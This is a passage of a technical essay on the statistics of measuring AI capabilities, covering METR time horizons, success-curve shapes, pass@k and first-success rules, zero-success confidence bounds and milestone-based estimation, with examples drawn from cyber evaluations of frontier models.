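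METR then checked how much other reasonable choices would matter, using Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest time horizon at the time. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Real models occasionally fail such tasks, and fitting the curve to these failures flattens all of it, because a flatter curve makes them more probable. METR tested the effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% point fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% point nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

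A pooling rule that lowers a system's estimated level when the system does better makes that level awkward to compare with a capability threshold. METR tried several remedies, including a curve that never rises above 99.5%, curves that fall off more gently, and smooth lines with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable options differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% point and 2 in the 80% point. A logistic curve with the same β for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests that a separate β for each model adds more noise than information.

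Errors in the human times flatten the curve, which pushes the 50% and 80% points in opposite directions. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One attempt to correct for these errors would cut the strongest models' 50% points by about 30% and raise their 80% points by about 20%. METR could not rule out any reduction in the 50% point between zero and 60%.

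Most of these changes stay within the published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. But the changes mostly lower the 50% points of recent models, so the uncertainty around the published figures is not symmetric.

### Whether one point predicts another

If the 50% point fixed the rest of the curve, an evaluator could measure it and calculate the 10% or 99% point without further runs. Ord proposed a simple model that would allow this. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that for every minute of human work in a task, the AI agent has the same chance of making an error that ruins the attempt. The success curve is then

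p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50% point *h* acts as a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under this model, the task length at success rate *q* is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% point. The 80% point is therefore 0.32 times the 50% point, and the 99% point is about one seventieth of it. Ord argues that this curve would arise if a task consists of many steps that must all succeed and agents seldom recover from mistakes. He found that it fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter per system instead of two.

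The two curves are similar in the middle. For a 50% point of 2 hours, Ord's rule gives an 80% point of 39 minutes and a 10% point of 6.6 hours, while the true values on the invented ladder are 46 minutes and 9.2 hours. The rule is less accurate at the 99% point, where it gives under 2 minutes and the true value is 5 minutes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% point of 59 minutes and an 80% point of 15 minutes. The rule predicts an 80% point of 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

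Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's rule much less well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates its 50% point at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% point at 27 minutes on METR's original suite. The rule predicts an 80% point of about 93 minutes, more than three times as long.

Some of that gap may come from the measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the upper limit for Opus 4.5 on the original suite at 4.4 times the estimate. Both figures also predate the March correction, and the penalty tended to raise a strong model's 50% point and lower its 80% point. It is unclear how much the correction would narrow the gap for this model. The four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found also predates the correction.

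In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. He had been persuaded by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

p(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here *s* stretches or shrinks the curve, and *k* controls how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Ord was convinced because *k* came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He puts the typical value of *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and the value for humans at 0.37.

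With *k* = 0.6, the 80% point is 0.15 of the 50% point. That predicts 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer to the 27 minutes METR measured but still too long. A *k* of about 0.48, between the typical agent's value and the humans', would match. Ord had expected Hamilton's fit to give Opus 4.5 a value like this, but it gave one similar to other agents'. Ord says he is puzzled, though he suspects noise in the data for a single model.

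The choice of curve matters most at the ends. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull puts the 99% point at one twentieth of the task length that the logistic gives. If an agent is 99% reliable on one-hour tasks under the logistic curve, it is 99% reliable only on three-minute tasks under the Weibull. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he accepts that the data do not settle the matter.

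His revised explanation, that the hazard falls as an agent works, has a further problem. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) shows that how the risk of failure changes within a task cannot be inferred from a success curve. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task. Averaged over both kinds, the agent succeeds 58% of the time at 1 hour and 45% at 2 hours. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, the success rate at 2 hours would be 58% squared, or 34%. The actual rate is higher because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones, but an analyst who sees only the averages would think that the risk falls as the agent works.

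Zhao proves that if β is 1 or less, exactly the same logistic curve can result from constant hazards that differ from task to task, or from hazards that rise during each task. β is 1 or less whenever the 80% point is at most a quarter of the 50% point, as it is for Opus 4.5. The proof follows from long-established results in survival statistics, and Ord had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote.

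An evaluator can find the 50% point on the curve without knowing why agents fail. The cause matters when the evaluator extends the curve to untested success rates or task lengths, because several explanations fit the curve in the tested range and may predict different results outside it. It is safer to choose the success rate that the capability threshold requires and do most of the runs on tasks near the length where the agent succeeds at that rate.

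### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The logistic fit also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their baseline was the logistic curve with a shared β, which had beaten METR's usual version on 11 of their 12 measures.

They replaced the logarithm of human time with a function *f*:

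log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The parameter α is the system's ability, and β is the same for all systems. The function *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces. As tasks get longer, difficulty can rise or stay flat but cannot fall. All 26 systems share *f*, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR had tried splines before without success, and Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because it fitted a separate one to each model.

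Their second model combines this spline with item response theory. Each task has its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than its length suggests, and tasks in the same family tend to deviate in the same direction. The model also allows the results of repeated runs by one system on one task to be more alike than those of independent runs. To get the success rate at a given length, they average over the model's distribution of task difficulties at that length.

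The fitted function is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 20 minutes, a slight improvement could have raised a model's time horizon from far below the threshold to well above it.

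Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was left out once. They scored the predictions in four ways, including separate scores for the accuracy of the time horizons around 50% and around 80%, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 combinations of score and weighting.

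Much of the improvement comes from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For most individual systems, the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the strongest systems, the three curves nearly coincide. The reanalysis therefore changes estimates for current models little, but it shows that equal steps in human time need not be equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there could be another flat or unusually steep stretch among tasks longer than those now in the suite, and that fitting a straight line would not detect it.

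They also plotted each system's ability α, rescaled to METR's chart. The rescaled values were almost identical to METR's time horizons, and closer to them than the time horizons from their own second model were. METR's figures may therefore measure general ability on these tasks well but be less accurate as statements about human time.

### What repeated runs add

The meaning of a 50% point also depends on how consistent a system's results are across repeated runs of the same task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, these runs either all passed or all failed. If the runs were independent and the baseline's success rates were correct, this would happen in only about 60% of cases.

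A system can pass half its runs at a given difficulty level in different ways. If it has a 50% chance on each task, eight runs of one task will all have the same result less than 1% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, the eight runs will always have the same result. METR's data are closer to the second case than its fitted curve suggests, so a time horizon of 2 hours partly reflects which 2-hour tasks the system can do, and doesn't mean that it has a 50% chance on each one.

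Repeated runs on the same task also give less information about a rung's average than the same number of runs on different tasks. If the results of any two runs on a task have a correlation of 0.5, eight runs of that task are about as informative as 1.8 runs on different tasks. The ranges in the table above would then hold only if the ten runs on each rung used ten different tasks. METR's resampling by family and task accounts for this correlation, which helps explain why its intervals remain wide after thousands of runs.

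When tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, the 80% point becomes ambiguous. It can mean the length at which a typical task has an 80% chance of success, or the length at which the average success rate over all tasks is 80%. On the invented ladder, both lengths are 46 minutes. Suppose instead that half the tasks on each rung are as hard as ordinary tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as ordinary tasks a quarter as long. The 50% point stays at 2 hours, but the average success rate reaches 80% only at 22 minutes. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% points are off by about a factor of ten for similar reasons. In a reply, a statistician who does some work with METR agreed that an 80% point should be based on the average over tasks.

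Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the hazard changes during a task, which the success curve cannot show. If the hazard is constant on every task, two runs of a 1-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a 2-hour task succeeds. If the two short runs both succeed more often than the long run, the hazard seems to rise as a task goes on.

Zhao compared runs started at different times and found evidence of rising risk for the five strongest models on METR's original suite. On the current suite, the same comparison found such evidence for three of five models. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times and compared all pairs of runs, none of the ten strongest models showed rising risk. No analysis that Zhao counts as formal evidence clearly showed falling risk for any model, so Ord's revised account lacks support here too.

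The test relies on assumptions that METR's data can't verify. One is that a 2-hour task behaves like a 1-hour task continued for another hour. The results would look the same if longer tasks were simply harder from the start. Zhao suggests experiments in which agents get the same task cut off at several lengths.

### AISI's 80% points for hacking tasks

AISI applies the method to cyber capabilities and concentrates on the 80% point, which it estimates at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over a third of the task lengths are measured expert times, and the rest are estimates. The 80% point falls at shorter tasks than the 50% point, so a fixed set of tasks can measure it for stronger systems.

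AISI estimates the speed of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the 80% points of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that task length was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success rates. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% point had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. In a year, a length of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

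The doubling time estimate is based on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% points for software tasks, so two suites with different tasks and different human timings give fairly similar doubling times. This similarity doesn't support the absolute task lengths, because an error common to all the human times could shift them without changing the trend.

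Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of AISI's trends, but AISI could not tell whether this marks a lasting acceleration. The intervals around the two models' 80% points have very high upper bounds because both models solved nearly all the longest tasks, even under AISI's token cap.

To compare the 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a threshold stated at another success rate, an evaluator has to convert it to that rate. Ord's original rule gives a 50% point of 50 minutes, while the four- to sixfold gap on METR's suite gives 64 to 96 minutes. Extending the logistic curves behind the METR range to a 10% success rate gives about 10 to 27 hours. For an attack that needs to work only once in ten attempts, the evaluator would have to test the model on tasks of that length.

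## First success and the hardest task solved

If an attack only has to work once, it may hardly matter whether a system succeeds half the time or one time in twenty. Some evaluators therefore count a task as solved if the system succeeds at least once in several attempts. Pass@10 is the share of tasks with at least one success in ten attempts, and Pass@1 is the average success rate of single attempts.

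US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI institutes, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 succeeded in 34.5% of attempts (Pass@1) and solved 18 tasks, or 45%, at least once (Pass@10).

The first-success rule credits a system with the hardest task it has ever solved. Measured by first solve time, the hardest task o1 solved took the fastest human team 75 minutes. Yet o1 failed all ten attempts at a cryptography task that a team had solved in 29 minutes. A high result under this rule therefore doesn't mean the system can solve every easier task.

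"First success" can also mean the date on which any model first solves a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots the hardest task that any model had solved by each release date. This line can never fall, and it can rise either because models improve or because evaluators test more of them. On the invented ladder, the system has a 22% chance of at least one success in five runs at the 16-hour rung. If ten equally able systems each get five runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%, and that success would raise the record even though no system is better than the others.

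### Bova, Di Stefano and Han's model

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out what happens when evaluators estimate a system's level by the most severe danger they detect. They put all dangers on a single scale, *y*, and assume that tests can be ordered along it. The system has a true level, *y*ₜ, which rises over time. The estimate is

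ŷ = the highest level *y* at which a test detects the danger

How close ŷ comes to the true level depends on the test sensitivity, r(y), which describes how good the tests are at each level. In a narrow strip of the scale with width *d*, the chance that a test detects the danger is about r(y) × *d*. For the estimate to end up at or below some level *x*, every test between *x* and the true level has to miss. Multiplying the chances of a miss over all these strips, and making the strips ever narrower, gives

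P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from *x* to *y*ₜ

The integral adds up the testing effort between *x* and the true level, and the more effort there is, the less likely the estimate is to fall as low as *x*. The multiplication assumes that missing the danger on a harder test doesn't change the chance of detecting it on an easier one.

If the sensitivity has the same value *k* everywhere, the integral is just *k* times the distance from *x* to the true level. The average error, or bias, is then

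E[ŷ] − *y*ₜ = −(1 − e^(−k·*y*ₜ)) / k

As the true level rises, this soon settles at −1/k. With a sensitivity of 2, the estimate is on average half a unit too low, and with a sensitivity of 0.5 it is two units too low. (Bova and colleagues call the bias positive, but their formula gives a negative number, since the estimate can never exceed the true level.)

The chance of noticing that a system has crossed a capability threshold *y** is

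P(ŷ ≥ y*) = 1 − e^(−k(*y*ₜ − y*))

The probability that evaluators have noticed the crossing is zero at the threshold and grows as the system moves past it. One unit above the threshold, the probability is 86% if *k* is 2 and 39% if *k* is 0.5.

The delay follows from the same formula. In Bova and colleagues' example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and the true level rises by one unit per time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a step on average. The less sensitive ones take 1.5 steps and have just under a 10% chance of never detecting it. This can happen because Bova and colleagues assume that a test keeps its result as systems improve, so only the tests between the old level and the new one add information.

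If evaluators have few tests for severe dangers, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never noticing the crossing rises to about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. If the threshold itself is above level 6, that chance exceeds 80%.

If all the effort goes into tests of severe dangers, the estimate stays far too low while the system approaches the threshold, and policymakers get no warning that it is close. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers. They haven't fitted their model to real tests, because the sensitivity of an actual test suite is hard to work out.

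### When rare successes push the estimate up

Bova and colleagues assume that a system always fails tests above its true level, so their model's estimate can be too low but never too high. They assume this to keep the mathematics tractable, and they acknowledge that false positives are plausible in real evaluations.

The invented ladder has no level above which the system always fails. An evaluator might take its 50% point, 2 hours, as its true level. But the system also solves 27% of 4-hour tasks and 2% of 32-hour tasks, and any one of these successes raises the hardest rung solved. How often this happens depends on the number of runs:

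| Hardest rung solved | 1 run per rung | 10 runs per rung | 100 runs per rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h or more | 40% | 99% | over 99% |
| 8 h or more | 18% | 86% | over 99% |
| 16 h or more | 6% | 49% | over 99% |
| 32 h | 2% | 17% | 84% |

The median result is 2 hours with one run per rung, 8 hours with ten, and 32 hours, the top of the ladder, with a hundred. If the ladder had harder rungs and the same curve continued, the median with a hundred runs would be 64 hours.

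In Bova and colleagues' model, more testing therefore brings the estimate closer to the true level from below, whereas on the ladder it pushes the estimate past the 50% point and keeps raising it. On a logistic curve the chance of success never reaches zero, so there is no hardest task that the system could ever do. An evaluator therefore can't make every success legitimate by defining the true level as that task.

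A short calculation shows what "at least one success in *n* runs" measures at a single rung. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to one half gives the success rate at which the system has an even chance of at least one success:

p = 1 − 2^(−1/n)

The success rate per run that gives an even chance of at least one success is 50% for one run, 12.9% for five runs, 6.7% for ten and 0.69% for a hundred. Counting any success in ten runs is therefore roughly the same as reading the success curve at its 6.7% point. On the invented ladder, that point is at 12.4 hours, while the point for a hundred runs is at about 63 hours, five times as long. METR's curves are flatter, with β between about 0.77 and 1. If they keep their shape at low success rates, going from ten runs to a hundred would multiply the length by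 ten to twenty.

### Runs that succeed or fail together

The formula fails if repeated runs of a task tend to have the same result, as they do in METR's data. The average success rate on the 8-hour rung is 12%, so ten independent runs would have a 72% chance of at least one success. But if the system always solves 12% of 8-hour tasks and never solves the others, ten runs of one task have a 12% chance, the same as a single run. If any two runs of a task have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 30%, assuming that success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, a standard choice.

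o1's results were strongly correlated across attempts at the same task. If o1 had had a 34.5% chance of success on every attempt at every Cybench task, it should have solved about 39 of the 40 tasks at least once in ten attempts, but it solved 18. On at least 33 tasks, it either succeeded all ten times or failed all ten times.

Correlation between runs on the same task makes Pass@10 depend less on the number of runs and more on the choice of tasks. Ten runs on ten different 8-hour tasks still have a 72% chance of at least one success, even if the system solves each task either every time or never. Similarly, retrying may help an attacker little against one target that the system can't break, but an attacker who would accept any of a hundred companies gets a new chance with each one.

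### Whether one success shows a danger

The case for the first-success rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker can try again after a failure.
2. One success is enough to cause the harm.
3. Therefore, one success in testing shows that the system is dangerous.

US AISI and UK AISI give the first premise as their reason for using Pass@10. They apply it to tasks where a user can efficiently check whether the system has succeeded, and so can keep trying until it does. This reasoning fits someone searching for flaws in their own copy of a program, but it fits less well when a failed attempt alerts the target or when an attacker can't tell a working weapon from a useless one.

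Retries also cost money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one full-length run of Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated network costs about $85. An attacker with a fixed budget may have to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. Retries help most on tasks that don't need long stretches of work. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs that each got a tenth of the tokens. Splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On the mathematics problems of FrontierMath, it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts.

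A single success is enough for some harms. For example, an attacker can reuse a working exploit for a widely used program. Other harms, such as a campaign against hundreds of companies, take many successes. One of the two versions of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks requires exploits in *many* hardened systems, so a single exploit would not meet it.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. One success in ten independent runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.25% to 44.5%, at 95% confidence, so an attacker might need two attempts or four hundred. The result does refute a claim that the system can't do the task at all, which matters because developers often use these tests to argue that. The rule is sound for that purpose but much weaker as an estimate of how far up the ladder of tasks a system can get.

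The hardest rung solved often depends on a single run. If two evaluators each do ten runs per rung on the invented ladder, they report different rungs 71% of the time, and about a quarter of the time their answers differ by a factor of four or more. Reporting the hardest rung solved is cautious only if evaluators do enough runs, because with few runs they can miss a rare ability completely. With enough runs, the rule can be defended on the grounds that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, so evaluators should accept an estimate that is sometimes too high.

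A developer can get a lower estimate by doing fewer runs. Evaluators can fix the number in advance and publish it, so that readers can use the formula above to see roughly which point on the curve the result represents. Tasks don't all need the same number of runs. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a procedure that keeps testing a task until the estimate of its success rate is precise enough. In an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten rounds, this removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs. The procedure is also more cautious for weak models, where rare successes matter most. Evaluators shouldn't stop at the first success and report the result as if it came from one run.

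Selective reruns have a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a bug caused a failure at the 16-hour rung and runs the task again, up to ten times in all, but never repeats a success. The chance of recording a success rises from 5% to 38%. Banning reruns would also be wrong, because a bug can make a capable system fail. US AISI and UK AISI looked for such problems on a separate set of practice tasks, fixed what they found and then reran the full set, including tasks the system had already passed.

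A correct guess can be more misleading than a lucky run. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 94% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts, so Pass@10 is useless for such questions. In UK AISI's hacking tasks, the answer is usually a random string that a system can't realistically guess. If a system finds a working exploit by luck, an attacker could still use it.

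McFadyen and colleagues guard against one-off successes by counting a task as solved only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs. Lucky successes were a particular risk because a model could submit up to 999 answers in a single run on five of their seven benchmarks. On the invented ladder, requiring two successes instead of one lowers the median result from 8 hours to 2, and the chance of a result of 16 hours or more from 28% to 2%. But the rule also misses most rare abilities, since a system that can carry out an attack one time in ten would pass only 8% of the time.

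McFadyen and colleagues therefore also report how often a model succeeds on the tasks it has solved at least once. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis. They also solved them more consistently on every benchmark except a set of medical conversations, an improvement that a count of solved tasks alone would have missed.

Evaluators can also err by explaining away a real success. Bova and colleagues list this as a barrier to effective testing, noting that people close to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then focus on justifying the dismissal. Evaluators are less tempted to do this if they decided to require a second success before they saw the results.

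### The first complete attack on "The Last Ones"

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network of roughly 20 machines. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and its newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, though AISI later reported 3 of 10.

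Under the first-success rule, all of these results count the same. This is practical, since nobody has to establish whether GPT-5.5 succeeded twice or three times to conclude that it can complete the attack. But the rule also treats the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview as equal, when the newer one may be twice as reliable. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to tell, because even if both had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

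An evaluator who counts only complete attacks would miss that the two models got almost equally far on most attempts. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview took over the network in three of its ten attempts, finishing all 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 never finished. But Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps overall, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16.

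The date of the first complete attack also depends on how many attempts AISI gave each model. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got ten full-length attempts, the same as Mythos Preview, but several earlier models got only five. A model with a 10% chance of finishing on each attempt would have a 59% chance of failing all five and a 35% chance of failing all ten. An earlier model might therefore have completed the attack if it had been given more attempts.

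The simulation also doesn't test whether an attacker could retry, because it has no defenders to respond to alarms. In a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert defenders, who could then block any further attempts.

### Toxicology and the benchmark dose

Toxicologists have long had a similar problem with safe doses of chemicals. Traditionally, they give groups of animals different doses and compare each group with untreated animals. *An interdisciplinary framework for derivation of occupational exposure limits* defines the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level as the lowest dose at which harm is significantly more common or more severe. The highest dose without a significant effect is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, which regulators usually start from when they set a limit.

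A low dose is like a hard task because the effect is rare in both cases and a small study can easily miss it. If a dose harms 10% of animals, a group of ten will show no harm 35% of the time. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* notes that studies with low statistical power tend to give higher no-effect levels, which make a chemical look safer. The no-effect level also depends on which doses the researchers chose, much as the hardest task solved depends on which tasks were included.

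A dose with no observed effect can also have a real one. The same authority's update on the *use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* gives an example using body weights from an animal study. Weights differed significantly from untreated animals' weights at 215 and 419 mg/kg but not at 76 mg/kg, so 76 mg/kg would count as the no-effect level. Yet the data could not rule out a weight loss of up to 4.7% at that dose.

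The alternative is to fit a curve to the results at all doses and read off the dose that produces a chosen effect. This dose is called the benchmark dose, and *Simulation-based assessment of model selection criteria* credits Crump with first formalising it. *Review on Predictive Models and Integration Strategies for Holistic Impact Assessment* reports that toxicologists commonly choose a change of 5% or 10% relative to untreated animals. They normally use the lower end of the dose's uncertainty interval, so that a poor study leads to a stricter limit.

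On the invented ladder, the same procedure gives a 10% point of 9.2 hours. For a dangerous capability, a cautious evaluator would use the upper end of the interval, which is about 19 hours with ten runs per rung and about 12 hours with a hundred. Under the first-success rule, going from ten runs per rung to a hundred raises the median estimate from 8 hours to 32. A developer who hopes to stay below a capability threshold therefore benefits from less testing under the first-success rule, but from more testing if the evaluator uses the upper end of a fitted interval.

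The comparison is limited because some untreated animals fall ill anyway, so toxicologists need a significant difference before they blame the chemical. When a system has no chance of guessing a random string, one success proves, without any such comparison, that it can sometimes find the string. *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* describes the older method, the no-effect level, as still the most common starting point for pesticide limits in the European Union, where a regulation requires it.

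## What can be concluded when every attempt fails

Ten failures don't prove that a system can't do a task, though a single success would prove that it sometimes can. The invented system completes about 5% of 16-hour tasks, so if an evaluator gives it ten of them, it will fail all ten 62% of the time. Developers use records like this to argue that a model is safe to release, so it matters how capable a model could be and still fail every attempt.

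### The bound from zero successes

The formula for repeated runs, in which *n* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, also gives an upper bound on the success rate *p*. At 97.5% confidence, the bound is the rate at which ten failures in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) = 0.31

Any success rate above 31% would produce ten failures in ten attempts less than 2.5% of the time, so the evaluator rejects those rates but can't rule out lower ones. On the invented ladder, the system succeeds 31% of the time at tasks of about 3.5 hours. Ten failures on the 16-hour rung alone therefore can't show that those tasks are harder for the system than 3.5-hour ones.

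| Failures without a success | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 368 | 1% |
| 3,688 | 0.1% |

Beyond the first few rows, the bound is roughly 3.7 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a success rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. At 95% confidence, 299 runs that all fail rule out a success rate of 1% or more.

If all ten runs used the same 16-hour task, the bound applies to that task and not to the rung's average.

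Published results often leave out what a reader needs for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how several developers report zero or near-zero results. Its OpenAI example concerns repeated runs of one task, its Anthropic example counts tasks with 30 attempts each, and its Gemini example allows 5 to 30 attempts per challenge, depending on complexity. A challenge that Gemini "failed" could therefore have a success rate of up to 12% if it was attempted 30 times, or up to 52% if it was attempted 5 times. A reported "0%" may even include a success, since one success in 250 attempts rounds to zero.

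Some success rates are too low to detect in any practical number of runs. If a system succeeds once in 1,000 runs on average, a hundred runs will all fail about 90% of the time. A harmless system would always fail all of them, so a hundred failures barely distinguish the two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that for any cap on the number of roughly independent runs, there is a minimum rate below which a record of zero harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. However, a judge who also flags borderline answers counts more events, which can raise the rate above this minimum.

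### The milestone method

A failed run also doesn't show which part of the task the system can't do. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing what it had obtained earlier in a task, but checks at intermediate points showed that it had mostly never reached that step.

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to get more out of such failures, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The evaluator splits a task into milestones that the system must pass in a fixed order. At each milestone, the evaluator starts the system as if it had already passed the earlier ones, runs it several times and records the success rate. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

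P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all earlier steps)

AISI also counts completed steps on "The Last Ones", but its runs start from the beginning, so only runs that get as far as the late steps give information about them. The milestone method tests each step in its own runs. The starting state for these runs can come from a human-written solution or from an earlier run in which the system passed the previous steps.

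Take a task with two steps, each with a success rate of 1 in 20. The true rate for the whole task is 1 in 400, or 0.25%. If the evaluator runs the whole task 100 times, about 95 runs fail at the first step and only about five reach the second. There is a 78% chance that no run succeeds and the estimate is zero. If the evaluator instead runs each step separately 100 times, which takes roughly the same amount of work because each step is only part of the task, the chance of a zero estimate is about 1%. The variance of the estimate is about nine and a half times lower, so the typical error falls from 0.5 percentage points, twice the true rate, to 0.16.

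*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that splitting a task into milestones never increases the variance if the evaluator runs each milestone as often as the whole task. The proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds for the exact formula. The paper compares the method with subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the probability of rare failures.

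Milestones would help on the invented ladder too. Suppose a 16-hour task consists of four steps of equal length and difficulty. For the whole task to have a 5% success rate, each step must have a 47% success rate, given that the system has passed the earlier ones. Ten runs of each step take as much work as ten runs of the whole task, but the chance that at least one step has no successes is under 1%, compared with a 62% chance of no successes on the whole task.

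The evaluator can't replace the four steps with unrelated tasks from the 4-hour rung. The success rate on those tasks is 27%, and raising that to the fourth power gives 0.5%, about a ninth of the true rate.

Phuong and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task. They first assumed that every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely at each milestone, then updated that assumption with the results. On a task called "Implement paper", both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. The resulting limit was below 1 in 2,700, compared with 31% if the only evidence had been ten failures at the whole task.

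### Expert best-of-N

When a system makes no progress on a step, its measured success rate there is zero, so the product of the success rates across all steps is also zero. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N, which measures how much human help the system needs.

Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples *N* possible next messages and sorts them by the probability the model gives them, with the most probable first. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there. If the expert picks message number *i*, the help costs

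log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

Phuong and colleagues assumed probabilities of 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and so on, which add up to 1 over an endless list. In information theory, naming an option that has probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits, so the first message takes 1 bit, the second 2.6, the third 3.6 and the sixteenth 8.1.

The evaluator converts bits into a success rate by raising 2 to the power of minus the total number of bits. If the expert picks messages 1, 3, 1 and 2 over four steps, the help totals 8.2 bits and the estimated success rate is 1 in 288, or 0.35%.

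Even the easiest step adds at least 1 bit. If all the sampled messages would have worked, the system needs no help, but the formula still halves its estimated chance of success. Højmark and colleagues show that no other conversion from bits to success rates can fix this. If someone adds trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", each one adds a bit but hardly changes the true success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so any conversion would give both tasks the same estimated success rate even though their true rates are very different.

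A correct calculation would divide how often the model chooses a useful message on its own by how often it gets one under the expert's guidance. This ratio is close to 1 on an easy step, but the formula never gives a value above one half.

### A test on ten tasks

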